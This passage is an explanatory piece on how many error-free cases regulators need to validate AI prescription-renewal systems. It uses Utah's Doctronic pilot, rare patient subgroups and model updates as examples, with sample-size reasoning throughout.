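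Checking the system's accuracy for a rare group of patients takes far more cases. Suppose 2% of patients are pregnant and should avoid some of the treatments. The first 500 patients would include about ten of them, too few to rule out frequent errors. Bringing the upper limit on the error rate for this group down to 1% would take about 300 pregnant patients, or 15,000 patients in total. It would be quicker to test the system on 300 invented cases, or to send every pregnant patient to a doctor. Such a fixed rule makes sense because there is little evidence for that group, not because doctors are always better at decisions about pregnancy.

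Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier Utah pilot with a wider range of treatments, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review the first 250 patients before the renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no errors in all 1,250 cases would put the overall error rate below about 0.24%. But if patients were spread evenly, each drug would have only six or seven. Evidence about one blood pressure drug is useful for similar ones, so Utah doesn't need 3,000 cases of each, but it is less useful for a drug for depression.

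Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with doctors in the pilot's first five months. But the sample was small, and the doctors who judged the AI worked for Doctronic. Utah's AI office has since begun an independent review.

The number of cases a regulator should require depends on what it wants to establish. If doctors are known to make serious errors in 1% of similar cases, about 300 error-free cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is lower, whether the cases involve acne or cancer. If the regulator instead wants to limit the expected loss per case to €1, the AI would need about 3,000 error-free cases if an error costs €1,000, and 300,000 if it costs €100,000. Doctors would have to meet the same standard, and few have records long enough to show that they do.

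Any such record covers only the version of the system that produced it. If Nolla Health replaced the underlying model after 500 patients, the new model might share most of the old one's strengths but have faults of its own. Utah could test the new version on the same 500 cases without affecting any patients, and go back to requiring approval in advance if its decisions differed in important ways.
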